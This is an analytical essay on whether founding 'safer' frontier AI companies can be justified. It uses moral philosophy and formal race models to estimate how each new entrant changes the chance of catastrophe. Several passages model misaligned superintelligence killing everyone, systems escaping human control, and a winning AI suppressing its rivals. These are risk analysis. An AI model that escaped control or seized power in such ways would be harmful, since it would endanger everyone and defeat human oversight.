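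Hare's critics doubted that all moral judgements work this way. Alasdair MacIntyre pointed to Captain Oates, who walked out into the Antarctic snow to give his companions a better chance of survival. We can admire Oates without thinking that he, or anyone else in his place, had a duty to go. A founder might likewise regard building AI as a personal calling. But Oates risked only his own life, while a frontier developer puts many other people at risk, and they can reasonably ask for a justification that does not depend on the founder's sense of calling.

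Don Locke made a more damaging criticism, that Hare's thesis is close to trivial because it only says that cases are alike unless they differ. Locke imagined someone who believes he ought to join the army but adds that anyone who sincerely believes he ought to stay at home should do so. This person breaks no rule of logic, because he applies one principle to everybody, that people should do what they sincerely believe they ought to do. Hare himself accepted that no substantive moral principle follows from universalizability alone. We therefore have to specify which principle the founders were relying on, and then see what happens when everyone may use it.

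### Three rules and five developers

The founders' reasoning fits at least three rules.

- **The belief rule:** whoever believes they are safer than their rivals may enter.
- **The comparison rule:** whoever is in fact safer than at least one rival may enter.
- **The safest-only rule:** whoever is in fact the safest may enter, and nobody else.

Suppose each of five developers sincerely believes that it is the safest. The percentages below are invented figures for each developer's true chance of causing a catastrophe at the same level of capability.

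| Developer | Chance of catastrophe | Belief rule | Comparison rule | Safest-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1% | May enter | May enter | May enter |
| Birch | 2% | May enter | May enter | May not |
| Cedar | 3% | May enter | May enter | May not |
| Dogwood | 4% | May enter | May enter | May not |
| Elm | 5% | May enter | May not | May not |

Under the belief rule all five may enter, including Elm, which is wrong about itself. The rule also conflicts with the founders' own premise that their rivals are careless or dishonest. Careless people tend to be poor judges of whether they are being careful, but a founder who wills the belief rule for everyone lets those rivals decide for themselves whether to enter. In Kant's terms, that is a good reason to doubt that a founder could rationally will the rule.

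The comparison rule excludes only Elm, and would do so even if every percentage in the table were ten times higher, because it depends on how the developers rank, not on how dangerous each one is. If a sixth developer with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe entered without permission, Elm would qualify too.

If every developer obeys the comparison rule for as long as it stays in the field, and not just when it enters, Elm has to leave because it is safer than none of the others. Dogwood is then the least safe of the remaining four, so it has to leave too, followed by Cedar and then Birch. Ash is left with no rival to be safer than. The rule can therefore justify a group of developers only while some other developer breaks it. The borrower's false promise has a similar weakness, because it works only if other people generally keep their word. The founders can reply that they differ from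 the borrower because he exploits other people's honesty, while they are responding to other people's recklessness. A rule for dealing with wrongdoers, they can add, is not defective merely because it would be useless in a world without any. This reply is fair, but it commits them to saying that at least one developer is in the field without justification, and every developer will say that the unjustified one is a rival.

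The safest-only rule allows only Ash if it governs who may be in the field at a given time. If it governs only who may enter, it can be much looser. Suppose the five developers arrived in order from least safe to safest, starting with Elm and ending with Ash. Each was the safest in the field when it arrived, so each was entitled to enter, and all five are now competing. For only Ash to remain, the other four would have to stop when it arrived. A founder who relies on being the safest therefore has to be willing to close the company if a safer one comes along.

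It also gives the developers no way to find out which of them is Ash. Each of the five believes that it is Ash, and four are mistaken. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, an article about weapons exports to oppressive governments, Christensen distinguishes between what the facts permit and what the available evidence permits. An exporter may have good reason to think that a sale will make matters worse, then learn that it made no difference because other suppliers were offering the same weapons. The facts permitted the sale, but the exporter still acted wrongly given the evidence available at the time. Christensen argues that an official who approves a harmless sale without looking at the evidence also does wrong, because anyone who supplies weapons to such a government should start from the presumption that they will hurt innocent people.

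A similar presumption seems reasonable for a technology that its own builders call catastrophically dangerous. If so, Ash would have needed good evidence that it was the safest developer to justify its entry. Being the safest would not have been enough, just as a lucky guess did not justify the official. The evidence would have to come from something other than the developers' own confidence, which is equally high in all five cases. When several groups each make this judgement separately, the group that most overestimates its own safety is the most likely to go ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

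So far the table has used a single scale of safety, but real founders fear different dangers. If the safest-only rule lets each founder choose the danger, it can justify one developer for every danger they name, and each may be right that it is the safest by its own measure. Five developers can't all be the safest on the same measure, but they can't determine by logic alone which measure to use.

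### What if everyone did that?

People often object to an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Marcus Singer formalized this objection in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961), arguing that if everyone's acting in a certain way would have undesirable consequences, nobody ought to act that way without a justification. *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* gives the example of Molly, who supports a candidate, Stephen, but stays at home on election day because her one vote will not change the result. She may be right about her vote, but Stephen could lose if enough of his supporters reason as she does.

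Kant asks whether one could will a maxim as a universal law, while Singer asks how bad the results would be if everyone did the same. Many acts together can also do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. The economist Roy Harrod observed that a million lies told in the same place and period may damage trust far more than a million times as much as a single lie. A fifth AI developer could do more harm than the first for a similar reason, if it convinces the other four that they can no longer wait.

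The obvious objection is that the argument seems to forbid too much. If everyone became a philosopher, nobody would grow food and we would all starve, but it isn't wrong to become a philosopher. Singer answered that his argument doesn't apply when it would also be undesirable if nobody did the act. Whether this exception covers AI developers depends on how we describe their act. If the act is founding a frontier AI company, then there would be no frontier AI if nobody did it, and so no careless rivals for the founders to protect us from. But the exception could apply if the act is founding a company to outdo careless rivals, because those rivals might be the only developers left if nobody did it.

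David Lyons turned this dependence on description into a general criticism, which Glover (1975) summarises in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. When a scientist is offered a job working on chemical weapons, the question "What if every scientist worked on chemical weapons?" has a frightening answer. But Lyons argued that the description must include everything that affects the results of the act. The proper question is then closer to "What if every qualified scientist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is that little would change. Once the description is complete, asking about everyone gives the same answer as asking about one person.

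Nobody proposes that everyone should found an AI company. Suppose the principle is that a group should enter if its entry would lower the total risk, given everyone else who enters. Each entry that follows this principle lowers the risk by definition, so every developer could follow it without raising the risk. But a founder learns nothing new from it, because she still has to find out whether her own entry would lower the risk.

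Some philosophers, among them Gertrude Ezorsky and J. H. Sobel, tried to save the test by limiting what the description may include about other people's behaviour. Glover objected that this can lead to disaster. A country that must ignore how its enemies will react might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that disarmed. Founders who defend their entry make much the same argument against leaving AI to their rivals. If Glover is right, nobody can refute them just by pointing out that the world would be safer if no one built frontier AI.

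Defenders of the founders may also argue that if everyone safer than the incumbents entered the field, most developers would be careful ones, which would be an improvement. In the example, the average developer's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 5% when Elm is alone to 3% when the other four have joined it. But the public has to live with all five. If each developer's risk stays the same and is independent of the others', the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe rises from 5% to about 14%. A world in which safer developers had replaced Elm would be better, but allowing them to enter doesn't remove Elm.

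*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives a more exact test of whether a principle is harmless when everyone follows it. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they all achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. In one of his examples, two parents who can't communicate can each save their own child from some harm or save the other's child from a greater harm. If both put their own child first, as ordinary morality requires, both children suffer the greater harm.

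Parfit argued that this can happen only when a theory gives different people different aims. The parents' aims differ because each is trying to protect a different child. If the founders all share the aim of lowering the total chance of catastrophe, and all do what best serves it, they can't end up in the parents' position.

Developers who try to enter only when doing so lowers the total risk can still end up raising it. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people's attempts to achieve its aims cause them to achieve those aims less well. Suppose five careful groups would each lower the total risk by entering alone, but all five enter in the same month, each unaware of the others, and start a race that leaves everyone worse off. None of them has succeeded in following the principle, since each would have done better to stay out, given what the other four did. The principle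 isn't at fault, but it is of little use to founders who plan in secret, because they can follow it successfully only if they know what everyone else is about to do.

If the founders fear different dangers, their position is closer to that of the parents. For example, a closed laboratory might worry only about losing control of AI, while an open one worries only about concentrated power. The closed laboratory's research makes AI easier to control, but its success concentrates power. The open laboratory spreads power by giving its models away, but then nobody can take them back.

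| Who enters | Chance of losing control | Chance of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only the closed laboratory | 9% | 12% |
| Only the open laboratory | 12% | 9% |
| Both | 11% | 11% |

The closed laboratory lowers the chance of losing control by one point if it enters, whatever the open laboratory does. The open laboratory's entry does the same for the chance of concentrated power, whatever the closed one does. So both enter, for reasons that are sound by their own standards, and the danger each fears is greater than if both had stayed out. This result depends on the figures. If each laboratory raised the danger the other fears by only half a point, both dangers would fall to 9.5% and both laboratories would be right to enter. But when their founders disagree about what is dangerous, each laboratory can be right about the effect of its own entry and the outcome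 can still be worse for both.

### "If I do not, someone else will"

The inevitability premise is a version of a much older excuse, which Glover discusses using the examples of a chemical-weapons scientist and British arms sales to apartheid South Africa. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a concentration-camp guard could use the same excuse, since others are always willing to do such work. Most of us would reject the excuse in those cases, but it is surprisingly hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

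Glover separates the argument from the excuse that what one person does makes only a very small difference. He imagines a village where 100 unarmed people are about to eat lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's plate. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts about doing this again. They notice that every plate holds 100 beans and that nobody can tell the difference between 100 beans and 99. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager.

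To avoid this absurd result, Glover proposes a principle of divisibility. When harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes to it is responsible for a share, even if nobody could notice that share by itself. He contrasts such cases with elections, where a candidate either wins or loses, and a vote that doesn't decide the outcome contributes nothing to it. The risk from AI is mostly a matter of degree, so ten companies that each add an undetectable amount are in the position of the bandits, and adding very little is a poor excuse for any of them.

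But divisibility doesn't answer the argument that someone else will do it. If a bandit stays at home and another man takes his place, the plates are just as empty. Glover responds by looking for side effects, because two people who do the same job seldom have the same effect on the world. The scientist who refuses could do something useful instead, while his replacement may not have cared about being useful. His refusal may also lower his colleagues' opinion of weapons research, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job to slow the work down from inside, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

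Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers may influence nobody by refusing, and on balance he might be right to accept. But Glover adds that a refusal by someone as well known as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The founders of AI companies are more like Russell. They are among the best-known researchers and investors in their field, and others notice what they build or decline to build.

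Side effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When some people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people stop buying. Belief in the inevitability of AI could grow in the same way. Every prominent person who starts a company because they think the race is unstoppable gives the next one another reason to think so. The premise may then become true partly because people acted on it, and those who acted early can't use it as an excuse in quite the same way as those who came later. It is difficult to tell how strong such a spiral is, and Glover says that we often can't predict where one will start or how fast it will grow.

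Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) describes a case even closer to the founders' argument. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he has small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The colleague replies that the work will go on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples, who would pursue the research with more zeal.

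So George is the safer alternative. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, will say he should obviously take the job. Williams thought many people would wonder whether that could be the right answer. He objected to the idea that George is as responsible for what the zealous chemist does as for what George does himself. Williams argued that a person's deepest commitments are part of who he is, and that expecting George to set them aside whenever someone else's plans make that the best option is an attack on his integrity.

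George has a better case than most founders in one respect, which is decisive for a consequentialist. Only one person can hold the post, so by taking it George keeps the zealous chemist out of that laboratory. A founder who starts a company leaves the zealous rival where he was, unless the new company takes business from him or changes how he behaves.

Williams's objection also applies differently to George and to the founders of AI companies. George hates the work, but most founders want to build AI, so they can hardly object that the argument forces them to betray their deepest commitments. The objection could apply to a safety researcher who thinks that nobody should be building such systems and joins a frontier developer only because a less careful person would otherwise have the job.

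Glover did not think that integrity mattered that much. He discusses Williams's other famous case, in which a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious that Jim should accept, not that he should refuse. Glover replies that if Jim refused in order to keep his integrity, nineteen people would die for it. He says that admiring someone who can't bring himself to shoot doesn't commit us to thinking the decision was right. A founder whose critics say that no decent person would build dangerous AI could similarly reply that, if entering the field really does save lives, it is selfish to stay out to keep one's integrity.

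Those who reject consequentialism need not accept every excuse of this form. Christensen discusses Victor Tadros's variation on Jim's case, in which the soldier means to kill only one villager and will do so whatever Jim decides. Jim will get some jellybeans if he kills the villager himself. The villager would be no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him. Christensen sketches an explanation that would also cover arms dealers. A dealer who says that others would have sold the weapons anyway is treating the victims' helplessness as an opportunity for gain. A funeral director also makes money from misfortune, but does so by making it easier to bear.

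A founder who becomes rich from frontier AI could resemble either the dealer or the funeral director. If the company makes people safer than they would otherwise be, it earns its money by reducing a danger. If it only avoids making things worse, it profits from the fact that nobody can stop its rivals. On this view, the founder must be able to show that the company reduces risk, not just that it adds none. A strict consequentialist has no objection to an act that truly makes no difference, but entering a market can make one. Christensen notes that an additional arms supplier may lower prices and so enable a regime to buy more weapons. An additional AI developer can also lower prices and extend the use of dangerous models.

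The argument also raises a question of fairness. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping push a car up a hill, because the others have to push harder, but not unfair to skip voting, because that makes nobody else's vote more tiring. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, objects that not doing one's share may be unfair even when nobody has to work harder. Either view counts against a company that enters while others are holding back, if their restraint gives it room to enter. The company benefits from their restraint and makes it harder for them to keep up.

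### Harm that several people cause together

A group can do something terrible even when no single member makes a difference. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, it would excuse them both, and nobody would have done anything wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group of people who would have spared the victim if they had all acted differently.

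Parfit applies the same thought to harms that are too small to notice. In one case, a thousand torturers each have one victim and turn that victim's switch a thousand times. Each turn raises the current too little for the victim to notice. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims are in as much pain as before, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. He thinks the torturers are acting just as wrongly as before.

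Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) tries to solve such problems by considering each person's expected effect, without asking what a group does together. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most customers have no effect on the number of chickens that farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether she will trigger an order should therefore expect to cause farmers to raise one more chicken, on average. In the same way, a new AI developer probably won't change its rivals' schedules, but it might. If there is a one-in-fifty chance that its arrival sets off a rush that adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, its expected contribution is a tenth of a percentage point. A founder can't treat that as zero just because the most likely result is no change.

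Some courts have faced a less dramatic version of the two-gunmen problem. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. None of the five companies protected him. If one had, he would still have inhaled the dust at the other four mines and fallen ill, so each company can argue that its failure changed nothing. Preventing the disease would have required at least four of them to protect him. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's conduct, and by that test all five companies would escape liability. But in some jurisdictions, judges drop the test when several wrongdoers have contributed to the harm, and hold each one liable.

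The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made a related departure from the rule in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). The claims came from workers with mesothelioma whose several employers had all wrongly exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose dust had caused the disease. The judges decided that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable.

Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability when several models contribute to harming one person, for instance by generating sexual images of them without consent, though they do not offer a full legal analysis. The asbestos example is strong evidence that "it would have happened anyway" is not a general excuse. It weakens the defense of a developer that neglects a safeguard because its rivals have done the same.

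But the mining companies claimed only that they had made no difference, while a founder who uses the safer-alternative argument claims to have made things better. That is more like opening a sixth mine with good ventilation. The owner has a real defence if the worker spends years there that he would otherwise have spent in one of the other five, because he inhales less dust, but if he works there in addition to the other five, he inhales more even with good ventilation.

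## How much risk does one more developer add or remove?

A careful new AI developer reduces risk only if it displaces something more dangerous. Simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate of how much safer it has to be than its rivals.

In a 2026 attack on marginal risk, David Krueger compared AI developers to badly secured virus laboratories. He objected to the concept's arithmetic as well as its morality. A company can make the marginal risk of its next model as small as it likes by releasing models in smaller steps. If a model looks too dangerous compared with the last one, the company can first release a model halfway between them, then release the dangerous one a few weeks later. A limit on how much risk a company may add in a given period would prevent this, but Krueger hadn't seen anyone propose one.

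Several companies also take these steps at once, which speeds up the "boiling frog" dynamic. If ten companies each increase the risk by 1% every month, the risk grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. Krueger thinks marginal reasoning hides the option of an agreement to stop, and none of the ten companies has to consider it.

Krueger counted between three and ten frontier developers, so he reasoned that one developer's share of the total risk should be between a third and a tenth. He doubted that such a small reduction could make an unacceptable risk acceptable. If the total chance of catastrophe were 20%, a tenth of it would still be 2%.

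### A race with one winner

Another reader of Krueger's essay showed why we can't simply divide the risk by the number of developers. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence, an AI capable enough to kill everyone. Each developer that builds one has a 10% chance of having aligned it, meaning that it won't kill everyone. All three are equally likely to build one first, and the first superintelligence decides the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent others from building a misaligned one later.

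Each developer has a 20% chance of failing to build it, so the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. That leaves a 99.2% chance that at least one succeeds. Success leads to catastrophe in nine cases out of ten, so the total risk of catastrophe is 89.28%. With two developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96% and the risk of catastrophe is 86.4%. The third developer therefore adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. With only one developer, the risk would already be 72%.

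Krueger accepted that his division had been too simple, and noted that it works better when the risks are small. If ten developers each have a tiny chance of causing a disaster, two of them will rarely both cause one. But if a third developer joins two very dangerous ones, most of the catastrophes it could cause would have happened anyway. Even an increase of 2.88 percentage points, however, amounts to an expected loss of about 230 million lives in a world of eight billion people.

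### How much safer the entrant has to be

In the reader's example, the third developer is exactly as unsafe as the other two, but founders who use the safer-alternative argument say they are safer. The calculations below are this report's own extension of the model.

Suppose the two incumbents, which together carry an 86.4% chance of catastrophe, are joined by an entrant that also has an 80% chance of building superintelligence. The chance that either incumbent builds it first is now about 66.1%, and the chance that the entrant does is about 33.1%. The incumbents still fail at alignment nine times in ten, so they contribute 59.5 percentage points of risk. To keep the total from rising above 86.4%, the entrant can contribute no more than 26.9 points. It therefore needs at least an 18.7% chance of succeeding at alignment, nearly twice the incumbents' 10%.

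The entrant needs this margin because its entry makes superintelligence more likely to be built at all. Without the entrant, there was a 4% chance that both incumbents would fail to build it and nobody would be in danger, but the chance that all three developers fail is only 0.8%.

Suppose the new competition also makes the incumbents hurry, so that their chance of alignment falls from 10% to 8%. The entrant then needs about a 22.7% chance of alignment to break even. But if it publishes safety research that raises the incumbents' chance to 12%, it needs only about 14.7%. Anthropic's founding case relied partly on this kind of benefit to other developers.

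Now suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive with or without the entrant, and that entry changes nothing else. Without the entrant, the chance of catastrophe is 90%. An entrant with the same 10% chance of alignment as the incumbents leaves it at 90%, while one with any higher chance, even 11%, lowers it.

The table shows how the requirement changes with the chance that the technology arrives. In every row, the two incumbents have a 10% chance of alignment and do not react to the newcomer.

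| Each developer's chance of building superintelligence | Chance that an incumbent builds it without the entrant | Chance of alignment the entrant needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 75% | 49% |
| 80% | 96% | 19% |
| 90% | 99% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The case for another developer depends mostly on the premise that AI is inevitable. A founder who is nearly certain the incumbents will succeed has to be only slightly safer than they are. If the founder puts their chance at 75%, the new company has to be almost five times as likely as they are to align the AI, which is a large claim when nobody has yet done it. Two people could therefore agree about how careful a new company would be and still disagree about whether it should exist. Altman's 2015 remark that almost certainly nobody could stop AI supported OpenAI's case more than anything he said about Google.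 Krueger rejects the premise of inevitability. He published a post called *AI is not inevitable* in November 2025 and named his new nonprofit Evitable.

### What the single winner hides

The model assumes that one developer wins and then keeps everyone safe from the losers. If instead every misaligned superintelligence causes a catastrophe, no matter who built superintelligence first, two developers with the reader's figures produce a 92.2% chance of catastrophe, and a third like them raises it to 97.8%. Even a third developer that was 99% likely to succeed at alignment would raise the risk very slightly above 92.2%. Without a single winner, a new developer can reduce the risk only by changing what its rivals do.

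An entrant that counts on winning must expect its AI to restrain everyone else's. OpenAI's founders said they feared DeepMind, and later Musk, having that kind of power. A founder who worries about concentrated power can hardly consider such power purely a gain in safety.

The model also leaves out misuse. An aligned AI that does what its user asks may help a malicious user make a weapon, and every additional developer gives that person another set of safeguards to try to get past and another company to steal from. The model leaves out timing too. If a third developer brings superintelligence forward by two years, all three have two years less for safety research. Lowering the incumbents' chance of alignment from 10% to 8% is a crude way to represent that loss, and the true reduction could be much larger or close to zero.

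Finally, the reader treated the developers' chances as independent. In a footnote, Krueger observed that developers all use similar technology, so their results are less like separate coin tosses than like one toss that decides the result for all of them. How much this matters depends on what the developers have in common.

- **Whether they can build it.** If present methods have an 80% chance of leading to superintelligence, and lead either every developer there or none of them, the chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, two or three. An entrant adds nothing, and it can break even by matching its rivals' 10%.
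- **Whether they can align it.** If everybody relies on the same alignment methods, which work for all or for none, the entrant's chance of alignment is also 10%. It has no way of reaching 18.7%.

A newcomer whose technology is similar to its rivals' is therefore both less harmful and less useful. The same applies to accidents in which there is no winner. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If a shared flaw accounts for the whole 1%, the combined chance is still 1% and the tenth developer adds nothing. If about half of each developer's risk comes from the shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the combined chance is about 5.4%.

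### When rivals respond

So far we have assumed how an entrant changes its rivals' behaviour. In a model of a race, the developers choose how careful to be, so we can see how their choices change when another one joins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later researchers still use as a starting point.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

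A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

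When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*). A team that cuts its safety a little becomes more likely to win, but the cut raises the chance of disaster only if that team wins, which happens one time in *n*. So each team has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows.

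Information increases the risk of disaster. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. The formulas give these chances of disaster when maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
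|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

For three teams that each know only their own capability, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%. Founders express this kind of enmity when they say they fear that a rival will become a dictator, because they would object to its winning even if its AI worked perfectly. Calling a rival careless is different, because it means expecting the rival's AI to fail. The more enmity a team feels, the more safety it will give up to win.

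More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With maximum capability at 5 and enmity at one half, adding a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.6%. So an ordinary entrant can make a race safer by being good at the work, but only if the race was already fairly safe.

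All the teams in the model have the same enmity and respond to the same incentives, so it can't show what an unusually careful newcomer would do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer to that question. Its firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

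They also found the best theoretical support for a safety-minded developer. If a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, since they have less to fear from falling behind. A cautious government project could have the same effect. But a private entrant also adds competition, which works against the slowing effect of its caution. It also has to make its commitment believable, and many founders have abandoned their original remedies when they needed money. Whether safety-minded entrants have slowed their rivals in practice is a historical question.

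*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies during the period when AI takes over AI research. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. With two companies, each uses 11% and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each uses 50% and the chance rises to 75%. With four or five, it reaches 81%. None of these figures is a forecast, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and used it to set the model's scale.

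The increase from 53% to 75% with a third company comes entirely from a faster race, because Gan assumed that the number of companies doesn't affect the total danger at any given pace. In an alternative version where every company adds its own danger, the companies sometimes slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

In Gan's model, requiring all three companies to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5% lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because the companies offset some of the extra protection by going faster. A common speed limit lowered it to 6%, with the share of computing power devoted to safety still at 5%.

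One company's restraint achieves much less than a common limit. Gan worked out that when one company slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for commercial leadership is large enough compared with what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. With two companies, any prize is enough. With three, the prize has to be more than three times what each company keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Below those levels, the rivals speed up instead. An entrant that hopes to lead by example therefore makes its example less likely to work, because it adds to the number of companies.

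A new company also starts behind its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) identifies this position as a cause of unsafe development. Similarly, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, weak teams take the most risks when each team knows only its own capability. A founder who intends to be careful would have to remain so during the years of catching up.

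### Believing that you are the safer one

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) examines a developer that believes it is safer than its rival and must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the rival do so. A catastrophe would harm both by an amount *D*, whoever caused it. If the two are equally safe, *D* doesn't affect the decision, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way.

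That changes if the developer thinks its AI has a higher chance of being safe (π<sub>self</sub>) than its rival's (π<sub>rival</sub>). Being first now has an additional benefit of *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>), which Tan calls the saviour premium. If deployment costs *I* and the winner takes everything, the developer will deploy as soon as the AI is worth

(*I* − *D*(π<sub>self</sub> − π<sub>rival</sub>)) / π<sub>self</sub>.

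Suppose that deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 50, and the developer believes its AI is 90% likely to be safe. If it thinks the rival's AI is equally safe, it waits until its own is worth about 11.1. If it thinks the rival's is only 80% likely to be safe, it deploys once its own is worth about 5.6. If the rival's chance stays at 80% but a catastrophe costs 100, it is willing to deploy an AI that is worth nothing. The developers that take the danger most seriously and trust their rivals least therefore have the strongest reason to deploy early.

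Their reasoning is sound if the rival is more dangerous and will deploy. Tan's model assumes the rival will deploy, since its developer chooses only between going first and going second. But both developers can believe they are the safer one. Each then deploys sooner than it otherwise would, leaving both with less time for the safety research that would have made their AI more likely to work.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms deciding whether to deploy at once or spend a period testing. Similarity between their technologies encourages a race to the bottom, because a firm gains most from a head start when both technologies turn out to be safe, which is more likely when they are alike. But similarity can also make the firms too cautious. If testing reveals little, each would rather let the other deploy first and learn from its experience, even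 when they would do better jointly if both went ahead. An additional company willing to experiment could then be useful. This assumes that people can withdraw an unsafe AI after a bad first experience, which may be true of a faulty chatbot but is much less likely for a system that has escaped human control.

### Is the race itself inevitable?

In several recent models, rivals' determination to build AI depends on what they know and believe about one another, though founders usually treat it as fixed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that profit from advancing their technology and would both lose everything in a disaster. Once the danger is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, and both know that the other is rational, they always stop at some point.

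If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each wants to be the second to stop, and the race may never end. It also never ends if both think it likely enough that the other will carry on regardless. Two reasonable firms then continue until disaster strikes because each is wrong about the other. Faster news usually helps, but sometimes it leads a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped when the two would otherwise have stopped together.

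Remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 motivated Fudenberg and Koh's work. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it, and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Krueger noticed something similar in the reader's toy model, where a single developer has a 72% chance of causing a catastrophe. At that level of risk, even a company without competitors would be foolish to go on, so each company mainly needs assurance that the others will stop.

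Similar reasoning may apply to governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, each of which can race or observe a moratorium. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but makes its AI less safe, and self-interest can lead both to choose the moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If companies behave the same way, each new entrant adds to the kind of spiral that Glover described. The other companies also have to watch each new company's decisions and trust its promises.

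### The most optimistic founder decides

The unilateralist's curse, in which the founders most likely to act are those who most overestimate their own safety, grows stronger as the number of potential founders rises. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can do something that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everybody, but their estimates of the consequences contain random errors. If the act is harmful and each of *N* members has an independent probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

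Suppose that ten potential founders are no safer than the incumbents, but each has an independent 20% chance of believing otherwise and entering. The chance that at least one enters is 89%. Bostrom and colleagues were mainly concerned with acts that only one person needs to perform, such as revealing a secret. But a second AI company adds to the effect of the first, and on average two of the ten would enter.

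One historical example closely resembles the founders' argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. He was sincere and extremely well informed, but he misjudged how far Germany had got.

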